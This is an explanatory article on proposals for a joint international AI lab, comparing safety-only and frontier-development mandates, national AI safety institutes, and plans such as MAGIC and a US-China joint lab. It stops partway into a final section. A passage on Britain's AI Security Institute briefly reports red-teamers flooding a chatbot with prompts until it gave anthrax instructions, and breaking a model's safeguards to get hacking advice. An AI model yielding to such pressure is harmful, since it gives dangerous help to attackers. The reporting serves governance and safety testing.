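# Safety research or frontier development: the mandate of a joint international AI lab

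## What a joint AI lab is and what its mandate decides

A joint AI lab is a research body that several states found, fund and oversee together. Researchers, campaigners and governments have proposed one since the late 2010s, most often under the name "CERN for AI", after the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva. The plans share the premise that advanced AI research now costs more than a university or a small country can pay, but they differ on what the lab should do. In some, the lab would study how to make AI systems safe while companies continue to build the most capable ones. In others, the lab would build those systems itself, and a few plans would forbid everyone else from doing so. The lab's mandate determines which role it has. The mandate is the provision in the founding text that sets out what the lab may, must and must not do.

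A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model about as capable as the best in existence at the time, so this year's frontier model may be an ordinary one next year. Developers train it by running a learning algorithm over huge quantities of text, images and other data. The algorithm gradually adjusts the weights, which are the numbers inside a neural network, until the network performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and alter the model without repeating the training or asking the developer.

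Training takes more computing than any other step in development. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists data, algorithms and computing power ("compute") as the technical inputs to AI. It points out that compute is the easiest of these to govern because it consists of physical chips, which outsiders can detect and count. A large data centre has thousands of them. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to make a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

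In safety research, alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers and users intend. Evaluation means testing what a model can do and how it tends to behave, for instance whether it will help someone break into a computer network. Interpretability is the study of a model's internal computations to explain its behaviour. Evaluators can learn a good deal by sending a model questions and reading the answers, but interpretability researchers need access to its internal computations, a difference that matters a great deal to a lab without its own frontier model.

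### One name, several institutions

"CERN for AI" has always meant different things to different people. *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021) attributes the call to one advocate, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who wanted a large international collaboration on foundational research with results open to the whole world. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, once used "CERN for AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work) to mean a body that would coordinate safety research. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* quotes his remark while arguing for a third option, an inspectorate modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

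The European Commission has used the phrase for buildings. When its president, Ursula von der Leyen, promised in Paris in February 2025 to repeat CERN's success, the plan behind the promise was a set of very large data centres, or "gigafactories". A Commission spokeswoman told Swissinfo, for *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe's 'CERN for AI'*, that the reference to CERN was symbolic and implied no role for Switzerland, CERN's host. An opinion piece in Science|Business, *The European Commission is playing with words*, objected that CERN rests on a binding treaty among states, which twelve countries drafted so that they could build together what none could build alone. The objection is fair. A data centre is a facility, and somebody still has to decide what researchers will do in it. (CERN's own venture into AI is a separate matter: CNA, in *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare*, reported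 in October 2026 that the laboratory and the French company Mistral would build a model trained on simulated particle collisions.)

Sastry and colleagues distinguish versions of the institution by their technical objective. A "CERN for Frontier AI" would train frontier models, aiming to do so safely and to spread the benefits widely. A "CERN for AI for Good" would apply AI to public goods such as clean energy and medical research. A "CERN for AI Safety" would work on one public good, a better understanding of AI systems and better control over their behaviour. They also mention a more general version that would supply computing power to any large AI research project and have no research programme of its own. This version is close to what the Commission announced.

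RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) sorts what the American research institute calls "overlapping and competing" accounts of such a lab into five concepts. It proposes to assess each concept with Porter's five forces, a business strategy tool that examines an organisation's rivals, suppliers, customers, possible new competitors and substitutes. The tool suits a lab that would compete with AI companies and buy chips from a handful of manufacturers. It seems less suited to a lab that gives its findings away, because most of the value would go to people who never become customers.

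One joint lab is past the proposal stage, and it fits none of these descriptions neatly. On 2 December 2026, France, the Netherlands, Germany, Italy, Finland, Luxembourg and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). The Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) presents it as a public-private initiative. Libnanews reports in *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* that the states plan a consortium to pool public computing capacity and own a non-profit lab, which will hire researchers and choose projects. The organisers say the first phase has more than €1 billion in resources. Private partners, including the chip maker AMD and the German firm Schwarz Digits, are to provide €800 million of this over five years, partly as computing time and engineering help. The seven states are also considering contributing 100 million processor-hours a year,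 equivalent to about 11,400 graphics processors running continuously.

EFAI's researchers are to work on models of the physical world, new learning methods, simulation and tools for science. Libnanews does not list safety research among the lab's aims, and *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI*, in the Polish newspaper Super Express, does not mention it. Neither the lab nor the consortium exists in law yet, and the founders have not decided under which licences the lab will publish its results, models or weights. They expect to begin operations in the second quarter of 2027. Seven governments have agreed on a budget and an ownership structure but have left much of the mandate open.

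### What the lab studies and what it trains

Proposals often describe the lab only as "a lab for safe AI," which specifies what it will study but not what it will train.

Joint labs proposed for similar safety reasons can have different mandates. *CERN for AI*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, argues that making frontier AI safe and reliable is an unsolved scientific problem that the EU cannot leave to foreign companies working for profit. It concludes that Europe should build its own frontier models. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Lewis Ho and colleagues, starts from much the same worry but proposes an "AI Safety Project" that would give researchers computing resources and access to advanced models. Both labs would study safety, but only the European one would train frontier models.

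Under a safety-only mandate, such as the one in the Ho proposal, the lab studies alignment, evaluation, interpretability and safeguards but trains no frontier models. It still does some training, because alignment researchers routinely train small models to test an idea, or train an existing model further to see how its behaviour changes. The mandate therefore has to specify which models the lab may train, since limiting the lab to "safety" doesn't settle this.

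The Centre for Future Generations proposes a development mandate, under which the lab trains frontier models, usually alongside safety research. A development mandate does not guarantee that research. A lab could have the best model in the world and a small, underfunded alignment team, and its charter might not address the imbalance.

An exclusive mandate also restricts what everyone outside the lab may do. The standard example is MAGIC, the Multinational AGI Consortium that Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in 2023, which would be the only body allowed to develop advanced AI. A lab's charter binds only the lab, so the member states would have to stop their own companies from training models above a set limit and deal with states that did not join.

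Some plans fall between the last two types. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage compares today's AI industry to a world where one person constructs each building, because builders are not allowed to team up or do not trust one another's countries. His "CERN for AI" would let AI developers work together on a single secure project. If every leading developer joined, it would look much like an exclusive lab, although no law would stop new competitors. Brundage writes that he is not sure it is the right plan.

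### What depends on the choice

The clearest difference is cost. In *EU needs a CERN moment*, the Centre for Future Generations estimates that a world-class AI developer would cost €30–35 billion over three years, about a third of Horizon Europe, the EU's seven-year research fund. EFAI's first phase comes to a few per cent of that. The Centre advocates for such a developer, and its estimate already looks dated because *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* planned for a lab that could compete with the leading companies by 2026. A lab that starts later would probably need more money to catch up.

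A safety-only lab costs less than one that develops frontier models, but it depends more on companies. Chatham House, the London policy institute, observed in about mid-2024 that such a lab would be unlikely to control the most capable systems. It would need companies to give it access to their models and to share private details of their data and design. What the companies did publish would arrive late, and a lab that is always behind may struggle to recruit. Chatham House also saw a possible advantage: an intergovernmental body might persuade several companies to open their models to it and then compare them in a way no single company can. The main question is how much leverage the lab would have, and Chatham House doubted that voluntary commitments would mean much without regulation behind them. A development mandate reduces the lab's dependence by giving it a model of its own to study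 without restriction, but the lab still learns little about its competitors' models and has to buy its chips from a very concentrated industry.

A joint lab's effect on competition between states depends on who joins. Sastry and colleagues describe how rivals could build trust inside a shared project by raising their investments step by step, each matching the other. The more a state puts into the shared lab, the less it has left for a secret one of similar size. This applies only if the rivals are members. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) instead proposes a partnership of "bridge powers" that would build frontier models to avoid depending on a field dominated by two powers. Its members might well be better off, but the immediate effect would be to add a third competitor. Because a safety-only lab would not build frontier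 models, it would give states less to race over but also less reason to hold back their own programmes.

The mandate also affects what could leak. A development lab's most valuable possession is its model weights, and a thief who copies them has the finished product. Sharing the benefits makes the weights harder to protect. Sastry and colleagues consider sending them to licensed bodies in each member state, which could then offer the model locally, but call the secure transfer an extremely challenging problem. A safety-only lab has less to steal, but Chatham House notes that some evaluation work may require the ability to copy a company's model, which would create another place it could leak from. In its view, interpretability research may be easier to protect because it can often use older models.

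### Where the comparison with CERN and ITER holds

CERN, founded in 1954, provides machines that no single European country could afford. The main one is the Large Hadron Collider, a ring-shaped accelerator that smashes particles together. Physicists from hundreds of institutions use these machines to study what matter is made of. More than 10,000 scientists and engineers contributed to the collider over a decade. Each member state sends two delegates to the governing council and has one vote. The founding convention bars CERN from military work and requires it to publish its results.

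ITER is younger and has a more practical aim. Its members are the United States, China, Russia, the European Union, India, Japan and South Korea. They are building an experimental reactor in southern France to show that nuclear fusion, the process that powers the sun, can release far more energy than it takes to heat the fuel.

According to Sastry and colleagues, frontier AI resembles particle physics and fusion in needing expensive shared equipment before any work can begin. They also see CERN and ITER as evidence that geopolitical rivals can cooperate on science. CERN had agreements with the Soviet Union from 1967, and the United States, China and Russia all help fund ITER today. A computing cluster may even be easier to build than a collider, because its operators can add processors in batches, whereas a collider is unusable until it is complete.

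The comparison with CERN fails because a joint lab that trained frontier models would make a product that states compete to own, and particle physics does not. When CERN's experiments found the Higgs boson in 2012, every country gained the same knowledge on the same day, and none lost by it. ITER is somewhat closer to AI, because fusion power would be worth a great deal, but the reactor will not supply electricity to any grid, and its members can share the science long before they compete over power stations. A frontier model is useful as soon as training ends. A company can sell it, an army can use it, and one state's possession of it may worry another. If the lab published everything, as CERN does, everybody would get the model, including the people its members most want to keep away from it. Otherwise, the members would have to agree on who gets access, a dispute that CERN's founders largely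 avoided.

CERN also has no commercial competitor, whereas AI companies are ahead of public research and could come to dominate a joint lab that relies on them. According to *New CERNs for a fractured world* in CERN Courier, CERN's founders were mostly Western Europeans who shared a discipline and could enlist friendly diplomats. A new institution would have to span many more countries at a time of technological nationalism. Chatham House adds that a central laboratory is poorly suited to studying the values and social effects that are part of AI safety, some of which appear only once people use a system.

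Most of these objections apply more strongly to a development mandate than to a safety-only one. One country can use a method for detecting deception in a model without depriving another of it, as with a result in physics. Frazier's *Prioritizing International AI Research* compares CERN with another template for such research, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses the work of others and runs no experiments. For a lab that trains frontier models, the Oxford Martin blueprint cites both CERN and Airbus. Airbus is the more instructive precedent because European governments backed it to make a product and sell it against American competitors.

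## Proposals for a lab that only does safety research

The fullest early design for a safety-only lab is the AI Safety Project, which *International Institutions for Advanced AI* outlined in July 2023. The paper gave frontier development to a separate body, a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would develop or acquire advanced systems and widen access to them. It also outlined a commission to assess the science and an organisation to set safety standards. Several of the paper's authors worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, whose models the Project would have needed. At the time, no government had set up an AI safety institute.

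### The AI Safety Project

The Project would need a large amount of compute, a strong engineering staff and advanced models, which it would obtain through agreements with the leading developers. The proposal gives no figures for any of these. The equipment and the lab's international standing were expected to attract leading researchers, including some who would not otherwise work on safety. The Project was modelled on CERN and ITER, but governments would not run it alone, because companies and civil society hold much of the expertise.

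The lab would study how to make advanced AI systems reliable and harder to misuse. Its researchers would evaluate models, look for training methods that reduce the problems they find, and work on running models safely once people are using them, including security, monitoring and plans for responding to accidents.

The Project would publish its safety findings for the whole world. Under the proposal, member states could jointly own commercially valuable inventions from its other work, or license them cheaply, which would give countries a reason to join. In practice the two categories overlap. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell.

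Borrowed models create the Project's main security problem. A researcher with enough access could copy a model's weights, train an imitation on its answers or work out how to rebuild it. The authors suggested dividing information among staff, structuring access to the models, reviewing work internally and restricting membership. Restricting membership conflicts with their aim of broadening it beyond the expected founders, which were the American and British governments, leading AI companies and civil society groups. They wanted broad membership so that developers around the world would recognise and use the Project's findings.

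They were not very confident in the design. In a table that matches functions to goals, they marked safety research as "maybe" helping to ensure safe development and as no help in managing geopolitical risks. They also noted that the Frontier AI Collaborative would probably do its own safety research, and could become a leading safety project with extra resources. If so, the value of the research alone does not justify a separate lab. The case for one has to rest on some advantage of keeping it out of frontier development.

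### Later versions and what they rule out

The lab that Chatham House described about a year later would also have its own data centres and borrow companies' models, but its output would be closer to public infrastructure: benchmarks for model robustness, auditing tools, and datasets for detecting harmful bias. A representative sample of humanity would help decide what counts as safe, and researchers from countries with little computing power could take part. Because the lab would act as a broker, it would need both researchers and staff to manage relations with companies and governments.

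The American law professor Kevin Frazier was more interested in what happens to the findings. *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation* (Frazier 2024) proposed an international body for "risk research", which looks specifically for dangers from AI. The body would feed what he calls a research-regulation cycle, in which researchers identify the risks of a technology, experts turn the findings into recommendations, and lawmakers act on them and fund research into the remaining questions. His example is car safety, where an institute set up by American insurers crash-tests new cars, regulators update their standards in light of such tests, and the next generation of cars faces harder tests.

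Frazier doubted that a central laboratory modeled on CERN would work. CERN grew partly because several members closed their national physics labs and sent the money and staff to Geneva, and he saw little chance that states would do this with AI. He thought a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change was more feasible because it would need fewer resources. But an AI panel would have to report much faster than the climate panel, which takes six or seven years over an assessment, and would probably have to pay its experts instead of relying on volunteers.

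The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that works on threats to human survival, went further and left a joint lab out of its proposed Conditional AI Safety Treaty. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews treaty proposals made since 2023. The joint labs in those proposals mostly have exclusive mandates, sometimes with alignment research attached. The review also treats joint research as a possible incentive for states to sign, but rates shared benefits and trade as more promising. Under the Observatory's treaty, states would regulate all training above a compute threshold, and national safety institutes would audit the models. Industry, universities and the institutes would do the research that the treaty depends on.

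These plans differ in what they would forbid. Frazier would bar commercial research in the founding document, as CERN's founders did. He also admired CERN's ban on military work, but expected governments to resist a similar ban for AI because many want the technology for defence. Scholefield and colleagues would not exempt an international research institute from their threshold, so a joint lab that wanted to train a large model would face the same audits as a company. The Safety Project and the Chatham House lab have no explicit prohibition, but they would not train frontier models because their designers gave them other work.

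That is a weak safeguard, because a lab with a large computing cluster, good engineers and unsatisfactory access to company models would have an obvious reason to train its own model, and nothing in either design would stop it. Founders who want a safety-only lab would have to put the restriction in writing. Frazier left open whether his proposed body would only evaluate models that companies submit or also develop ways to make them safer. He warned that members might become less willing to take part each time the mission expanded.

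### The case for a safety-only mandate

The economic argument is that safety research is a public good, which people benefit from whether or not they pay for it, so each has a reason to let others pay. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* presents the Project as a way for states to pay collectively for work that would otherwise be underfunded. Frazier adds that companies gain little from looking for hidden or unexpected risks in their own products.

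His car example complicates this, because insurers paid for crash tests to reduce claims, and AI companies likewise have commercial reasons to make their products reliable. Public money therefore matters most for research that mainly benefits people outside the company, such as work on the risk of biological weapons or on risks that would appear only after several companies had released similar systems.

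Rival states would probably also find it easier to join a lab that produces test methods than one that produces a frontier model, though political obstacles would remain. Frazier reasons that governments will share data, computing power and experts more readily if they know that the results will not directly serve another member's companies or armed forces. Governments faced a similar question on a smaller scale when they planned a network of their national AI safety institutes. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) lists information that members could share at little risk, including testing software and a common definition of an AI incident. Other information is more sensitive. An institute may not want to reveal how it draws out a model's full abilities, since a rival could use the technique to improve its own systems, and a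 test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks bears on national security. Adan and colleagues expected the United States and its allies to hesitate over admitting the Chinese government, but suggested that Chinese universities or individual experts might join at a lower level of membership.

Finally, the lab would not compete with the companies it depends on for models. Developers would have more reason to lend their models to a lab that will never sell a rival product, and member states would not have to worry that the lab will overtake their own industries. The lab would also have less that is worth stealing. These advantages last only as long as everyone believes that the lab will stay out of frontier development, which is another reason to put the restriction in the charter.

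### The national institutes and their network

The closest working equivalents to a joint safety lab are national bodies. The 2023 proposal for the Safety Project mentioned Britain's planned Foundation Model Taskforce as a possible beginning for multilateral safety research, or even for joint frontier development. Instead, the taskforce remained British. The government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September 2023 and then turned it into the AI Safety Institute (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024, *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*). Britain and the United States announced their institutes that November, and Japan followed in February 2024.

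Araujo and colleagues found that these three institutes were all technical government bodies that focused on the safety of advanced AI and had no regulatory powers. Most of their work was on evaluations, but they also did some basic safety research, helped develop technical standards, and connected their governments with industry and with one another. The European Union's AI Office evaluates models too, but it also regulates the EU's AI market. France put more emphasis on innovation alongside safety.

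Britain's institute, now called the AI Security Institute, comes closest to the proposed lab. It has roughly 100 employees from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. Its "red team" acts as an attacker. The newspaper watched four experts ask a chatbot for instructions for making anthrax, which it refused to give. They then used a program to send it thousands of prompts until it gave a detailed answer. The institute reports such weaknesses to the developers, publishes research, and works with Britain's national security agencies on emerging threats.

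The institute's annual budget is about £66 million, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. This is less than one per cent of what the Centre for Future Generations estimated a world-class AI developer would cost each year. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported in October 2026 that the government planned to invest another £120 million in the institute. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) lists the sum in that autumn's Budget, as part of a package of more than £415 million for AI security.

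Its American counterpart received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A bill before Congress would raise this to $20 million a year, although its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the work will eventually need closer to $100 million. Estimates of the funding gap vary. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the British institute has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff, while Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British.

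The American institute's name and remit have changed more than its budget. In 2025 the government dropped "safety" from its name, calling it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In May 2026 its parent agency also dropped the word from the name of an associated consortium of companies, universities and other organisations. MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026) reported that the consortium would also work on AI adoption and promote American systems. By November the center was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

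The center had also lost two directors. The first left within days of his appointment in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. In June the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments of models, according to Transformer. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently become involved in supervising the center and that staff now had instructions to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared officials would soften or suppress findings the industry disliked, while others thought being closer to the president might bring the center more influence and money.

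This history supports Chatham House's argument that a joint lab would be better protected from political pressure than a national one, because an intergovernmental organisation has legal privileges and immunities and its members fund it directly. No single government could rename it or stop its publications in a few months. A government could still withdraw its money. Frazier recalls that in 2017 the Trump administration ended American support for the climate panel, which cost it nearly half of its annual operating budget. Other countries and the panel's reserves covered the loss, but the panel is small and has no data centres to run.

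Governments agreed to create an international network of AI safety institutes at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and scheduled its first meeting for that November in San Francisco. Its first ten members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Adan and colleagues described it at the time as a gathering of separate bodies with no formal procedure for admitting members or making decisions. They proposed a secretariat, joint funding and several levels of membership, with votes only for countries that had established institutes.

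The network has since dropped "safety" from its name, as the American institute had done. Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, calls it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and wants closer links between its members and the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. A network like this can help governments agree on how to test models. To become a joint lab, it would need its own mandate and pooled money, staff and computing power.

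### Would the lab take researchers away from the frontier?

The Safety Project proposal warned that the project might harm safety by hiring safety researchers away from companies. Inside a company, these researchers see how a model develops, talk to the engineers who train it and can object before a release. At a separate lab, they might understand the systems less well, and the company would lose their expertise. Chatham House raised the same concern, adding that researchers at a distance would be less able to notice risks as they arise.

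In reply, the paper proposed offering company researchers dual appointments or advisory roles, so they could contribute to the Project without leaving their employers. It also suggested that the problem might shrink if safety became a separate profession with its own established methods, as auditing is separate from running a business. The lab might also enlarge the field by recruiting people who would otherwise work on something else. Chatham House saw the lab as an alternative for academics and students who would otherwise join a large technology company.

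Dual appointments would keep researchers close to the models but could make their findings less credible. Frazier notes that officials and the public may distrust results from researchers with ties to industry, and Araujo and colleagues report similar criticism of the first institutes, which worked closely with companies. Industry ties can also cause political trouble. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, was briefly director of CAISI in April 2026, and Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. The difficulty would be greater in a joint lab, because staff from competing companies would work alongside officials from competing states.

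The institutes are so small that they can hardly have drained the companies of safety researchers. Britain's has about 100 employees and the American one fewer than a third as many. They also have more trouble recruiting than companies do. According to FedScoop, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told Congress that experts in testing could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted them to join the government for temporary "tours of duty". This might suit a joint lab better than dual appointments, because researchers would have one employer at a time and would take what they had learned back to industry. A lab on the scale of CERN would need far more people, so the objection that it would drain the companies is much stronger.

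### Would anyone have to use its findings?

A joint lab could do excellent research that developers ignore, and CAISI is the clearest warning of this. According to Transformer, CAISI has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, but nobody in the federal government or the leading companies is legally required to listen to it. CAISI appears to have tested an Anthropic model days before the government took the model offline, but its evaluation seems to have had little influence on what happened.

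British experience is more encouraging. The AI Security Institute cannot order a company to do anything either, yet developers use its results. Its red team broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and obtained hacking advice. Xander Davies, who leads the team, told The New York Times that companies try to fix the problems it finds and report back. OpenAI and Anthropic have also published documents with new models that list vulnerabilities the institute discovered. Companies have good reason to welcome such findings, because each identifies a specific flaw that they can often fix without giving up the product. A finding that a model needs months of further work, or that nobody should train a larger one yet, would be much harder to accept voluntarily.

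The usual reply is to connect the research to rules that companies already have to follow. The lab could develop a test, a standards body could adopt it, and a regulator could then require it. A stricter option is licensing. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal by Robert Trager and others under which a firm would need a licence to train a model above a compute threshold, and cloud companies would refuse to serve firms without one. Under the treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose, states would have to ensure that a model's development paused if the national institutes found its risks unacceptable.

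Such a rule is only as reliable as its tests. Britain's institute has itself said that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe, and Scholefield and colleagues repeat this caution. Small changes in a prompt's wording can alter a result, and no set of tests covers every way a model might cause harm. A regulator could reasonably act on a test that reveals a danger, but it would learn much less from a test that finds none.

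Giving the findings legal force could also make companies less cooperative. Adan and colleagues warn that developers may be less willing to agree to voluntary testing if they know an institute will share the results with other governments. Developers would presumably be even less willing if a result could halt a product. Gaining regulatory influence would therefore weaken a lab that depends on voluntary access, unless the law that gave its findings force also required companies to grant it access.

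## Proposals for a lab that trains frontier systems

A lab with a development mandate could stop work on a model when its own tests went badly, without having to persuade a company to act on its findings. Whether stopping would be a realistic option depends on who else is building similar systems, and the proposals differ most on this point. Some would outlaw all other frontier development. Others would merge the leading developers or have the lab spend more than any of them, and a third group would have it enter the market as one more competitor.

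### Why one developer might take more care

The main argument for a single developer is that it would have more time for safety work. Several companies have models of similar ability, so a company that delays a release for extra safety work risks falling behind a less careful one. They might all prefer a slower pace, but none can slow down alone without taking that risk. Brundage argues that a joint project far ahead of everyone else could slow down when it needed to, because a small rival would fail to catch up even if it ignored safety. He adds that the best security engineer and the best safety engineer each help only one company today, and perhaps not the one with the most capable model.

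Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, apply similar reasoning to states. A state losing a race for military AI may attack before its rival gains a permanent advantage. They consider disarmament a poor remedy. A country that gives up missiles can spend the money on schools, but one that gives up frontier AI also loses the medicines and economic growth it might have brought. Two rivals could instead both have the best model, because software costs almost nothing to copy.

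The lab's lead limits how long it can be cautious. If the next developer is a year behind, the lab can pause for roughly a year before it loses first place. Brundage accepts that outside developers would set this limit, and that the lab might have to guess it because some of them could be working in secret. A legal monopoly could allow a longer pause, for as long as states enforce it. A lab with neither a monopoly nor a lead gains no extra time and has the same reasons to hurry as any company.

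### A legal monopoly

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) describes how an exclusive lab would work. Member states would enforce its monopoly through a compute threshold, which the paper suggests setting at 10²⁴ FLOP. Governments would order cloud companies, which already track the size of the jobs they run, to refuse any above the threshold. Members would check one another's enforcement, keep a register of advanced chips, and deny chips and chip-making equipment to states that stayed out or broke the rules. Companies could keep building narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans or detect fraud.

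The lab's researchers would start with models about as capable as the best in existence and try to build equally capable ones that they could prove safe. They would move to more capable systems only after succeeding, and then slowly. If they could not prove a system safe, they would stop and wait for a scientific advance. The lab's first products would be tools for particular sciences, like AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. General-purpose systems would come later.

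This is the strictest safety rule among the proposals, and Hausenloy and colleagues concede that they have little evidence that anyone can meet it. They also acknowledge that the safer designs they have in mind could not compete with ordinary models trained on more compute. MAGIC therefore needs its monopoly, because if one large developer remained outside, the lab would fall behind it by following its own rules. *Taking control* (2023) likewise argues that a worldwide cap on compute would let MAGIC do its research without being drawn into a race.

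A 2023 opinion article in TIME defended the monopoly by comparison with biology. Governments ban research on engineering lethal pathogens or confine it to laboratories with very high biosafety levels, while ordinary drug research continues under regulation. The comparison supports strict containment better than a single lab, because many countries have their own high-containment laboratories, each answering to its own government. Hausenloy and colleagues allow for a network of fewer than ten coordinated labs, each with its own scientific direction, although they expect this to make security harder.

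Any state could join MAGIC, and the authors hoped that the United States and China would champion it. Members would not necessarily see the research, however. To protect its models, the lab would keep its systems off the internet, divide its staff into separate groups and make them sign secrecy agreements backed by prison sentences. The authors suggested that many countries join the moratorium but only a few take part in the most advanced work. A small country would give up its right to train large models and would have to trust the few members whose scientists worked in the lab. In return, it would get a share of the benefits and, if the plan works, a safer world.

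The authors leave the politics of the ban aside, but they expect national moratoriums in the United States and a few other countries to come before the treaty that founds the lab. *A Narrow Path*, which the campaign group ControlAI published in 2024, also puts national measures first. These should prevent anyone from building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) for 20 years. International institutions, including a joint lab called GUARD, would follow. In both plans, the ban ends the race and the lab gives states a lawful way to continue the research, which might make the ban easier to accept.

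Some campaigners now focus on the ban itself. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) calls for an international prohibition, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a draft treaty that would bar signatories from developing superintelligence at all.

If the ban provides most of the safety benefit, states may not need the lab. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues for an inspectorate instead, and MAGIC's design gives this position some support, because the monopoly depends on inspections. States that could find every large training run could use the same powers to enforce safety rules on several developers. They would not have to hand such valuable technology to a new institution, or persuade voters that domestic companies must close their most advanced projects.

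Hausenloy and colleagues reply that checking a finished system would come too late, because a model could become dangerous during training. They want people inside the project who can abort a run at the first sign of trouble. An inspectorate could station staff inside companies to do this, but both it and MAGIC would need reliable tests to know when to intervene. If the tests were inconclusive, MAGIC's mandate would require it to wait, whereas a company would have a strong incentive to argue that the inspectors had found nothing.

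### Merging the leaders, or outspending them

Brundage's 2024 plan would build a single project in four stages. Companies and governments would first develop chips and data centres secure enough to protect model weights from the most capable thieves. Their safety teams would then test one another's models and agree on the conditions for training more powerful ones. In the third stage, members would pool trade secrets and computing power to build systems well beyond human ability. In the fourth, they would distribute the benefits, for instance by offering remote access to the best model and releasing the weights of weaker ones.

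Brundage wants the United States to lead from the start. Its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) would help with security, and countries such as Japan and the Netherlands would join early because they make essential parts of the chip supply chain. He thinks the members could not put off the question of China for long. To persuade hesitant companies and states, he suggests conditional commitments, which bind each party only after enough others have made the same promise.

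The third stage would probably speed up AI progress. No company controls most of the world's relevant computing power, and each seems to have discoveries that would surprise the others, so pooling these resources should produce more capable models. Brundage calls this the most dangerous stage. As a safeguard, he puts security and safety in the earlier stages. But companies could continue their own research in the meantime, and members who had waited years for the shared model might press to start the third stage before the safety work was ready.

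Goldstein and Salib propose merging one of the best American labs with one of the best Chinese ones, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. Both governments would channel their AI investments into the new lab, which would amass the world's largest stock of computing power. It would train one base model and adapt it into two versions, one suited to each country's politics and values. Since each country would distribute its own version, both would presumably hold the weights. The two countries would also divide inference compute, the computing power used to run models, about equally, so that neither could run thousands of times as many copies as the other.

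The merger is meant to solve a problem of trust. If two rivals merely promised to share their models, either could hand over an inferior one and keep a better one secret. Goldstein and Salib argue that with a merger, each country would know it was at the frontier as long as the joint lab remained the best in the world. But a government could still send its second-best researchers, or combine what its scientists learned at the joint lab with secret work at home. To be confident that the joint lab was the best, each side would need to know what was happening in the other's large data centres, so this plan needs inspections as well.

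Safety has a smaller formal role in Goldstein and Salib's proposal than in MAGIC. They expect the lab to take more care because neither country would fear losing to the other, but they give nobody the specific power to halt a training run. If both governments valued speed for other reasons, such as economic growth, they could agree to go fast.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (January 2026) proposes combining a ban among members with an effort to outspend everyone else. The research group describes the note as unfinished and expects many of the details to be wrong. The note uses a demanding definition of AGI, under which AI must be able to do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. It models the project on Intelsat, the international organisation that the United States and its partners created in the 1960s to run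 communications satellites.

The founders would be the Five Eyes countries plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, would not be a founder, because leaving it out might make it easier for China to join later. Members would need permission to train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP and would have to show that the model could not meaningfully automate AI research. That limit is a thousand times higher than the one proposed for MAGIC just over two years earlier. States outside the project that respected the limit would receive a share of the profits, access to some models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. States that broke the limit would lose all AI-related trade with the members.

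The project would hire one or more existing companies instead of building a lab from nothing, and would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than the companies would otherwise attempt. This would bring AGI sooner, which the note would "gladly" accept in exchange for the ability to stop and start development. The note argues that even a pause of a few months could matter greatly if AI systems had begun to improve AI very quickly. Forethought also proposes that the members agree on a responsible scaling policy, which ties further development to safety tests and safeguards.

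A lead gained by spending is expensive to keep, and it may encourage the race it is meant to end. Forethought acknowledges that an alliance of democracies would be less likely to include China than a project under the United Nations, and that this could lead to racing or conflict. China would see a group of its rivals building AGI with the largest training runs in history. The offer of profits and guarantees might reassure China, but only if it believed the group would keep its promises after gaining a decisive advantage.

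### Competing without a monopoly or a lead

Unlike the first two groups, the proposals in the third aim mainly to end their home countries' dependence on American and Chinese AI, and they describe responsible development as one of the benefits.

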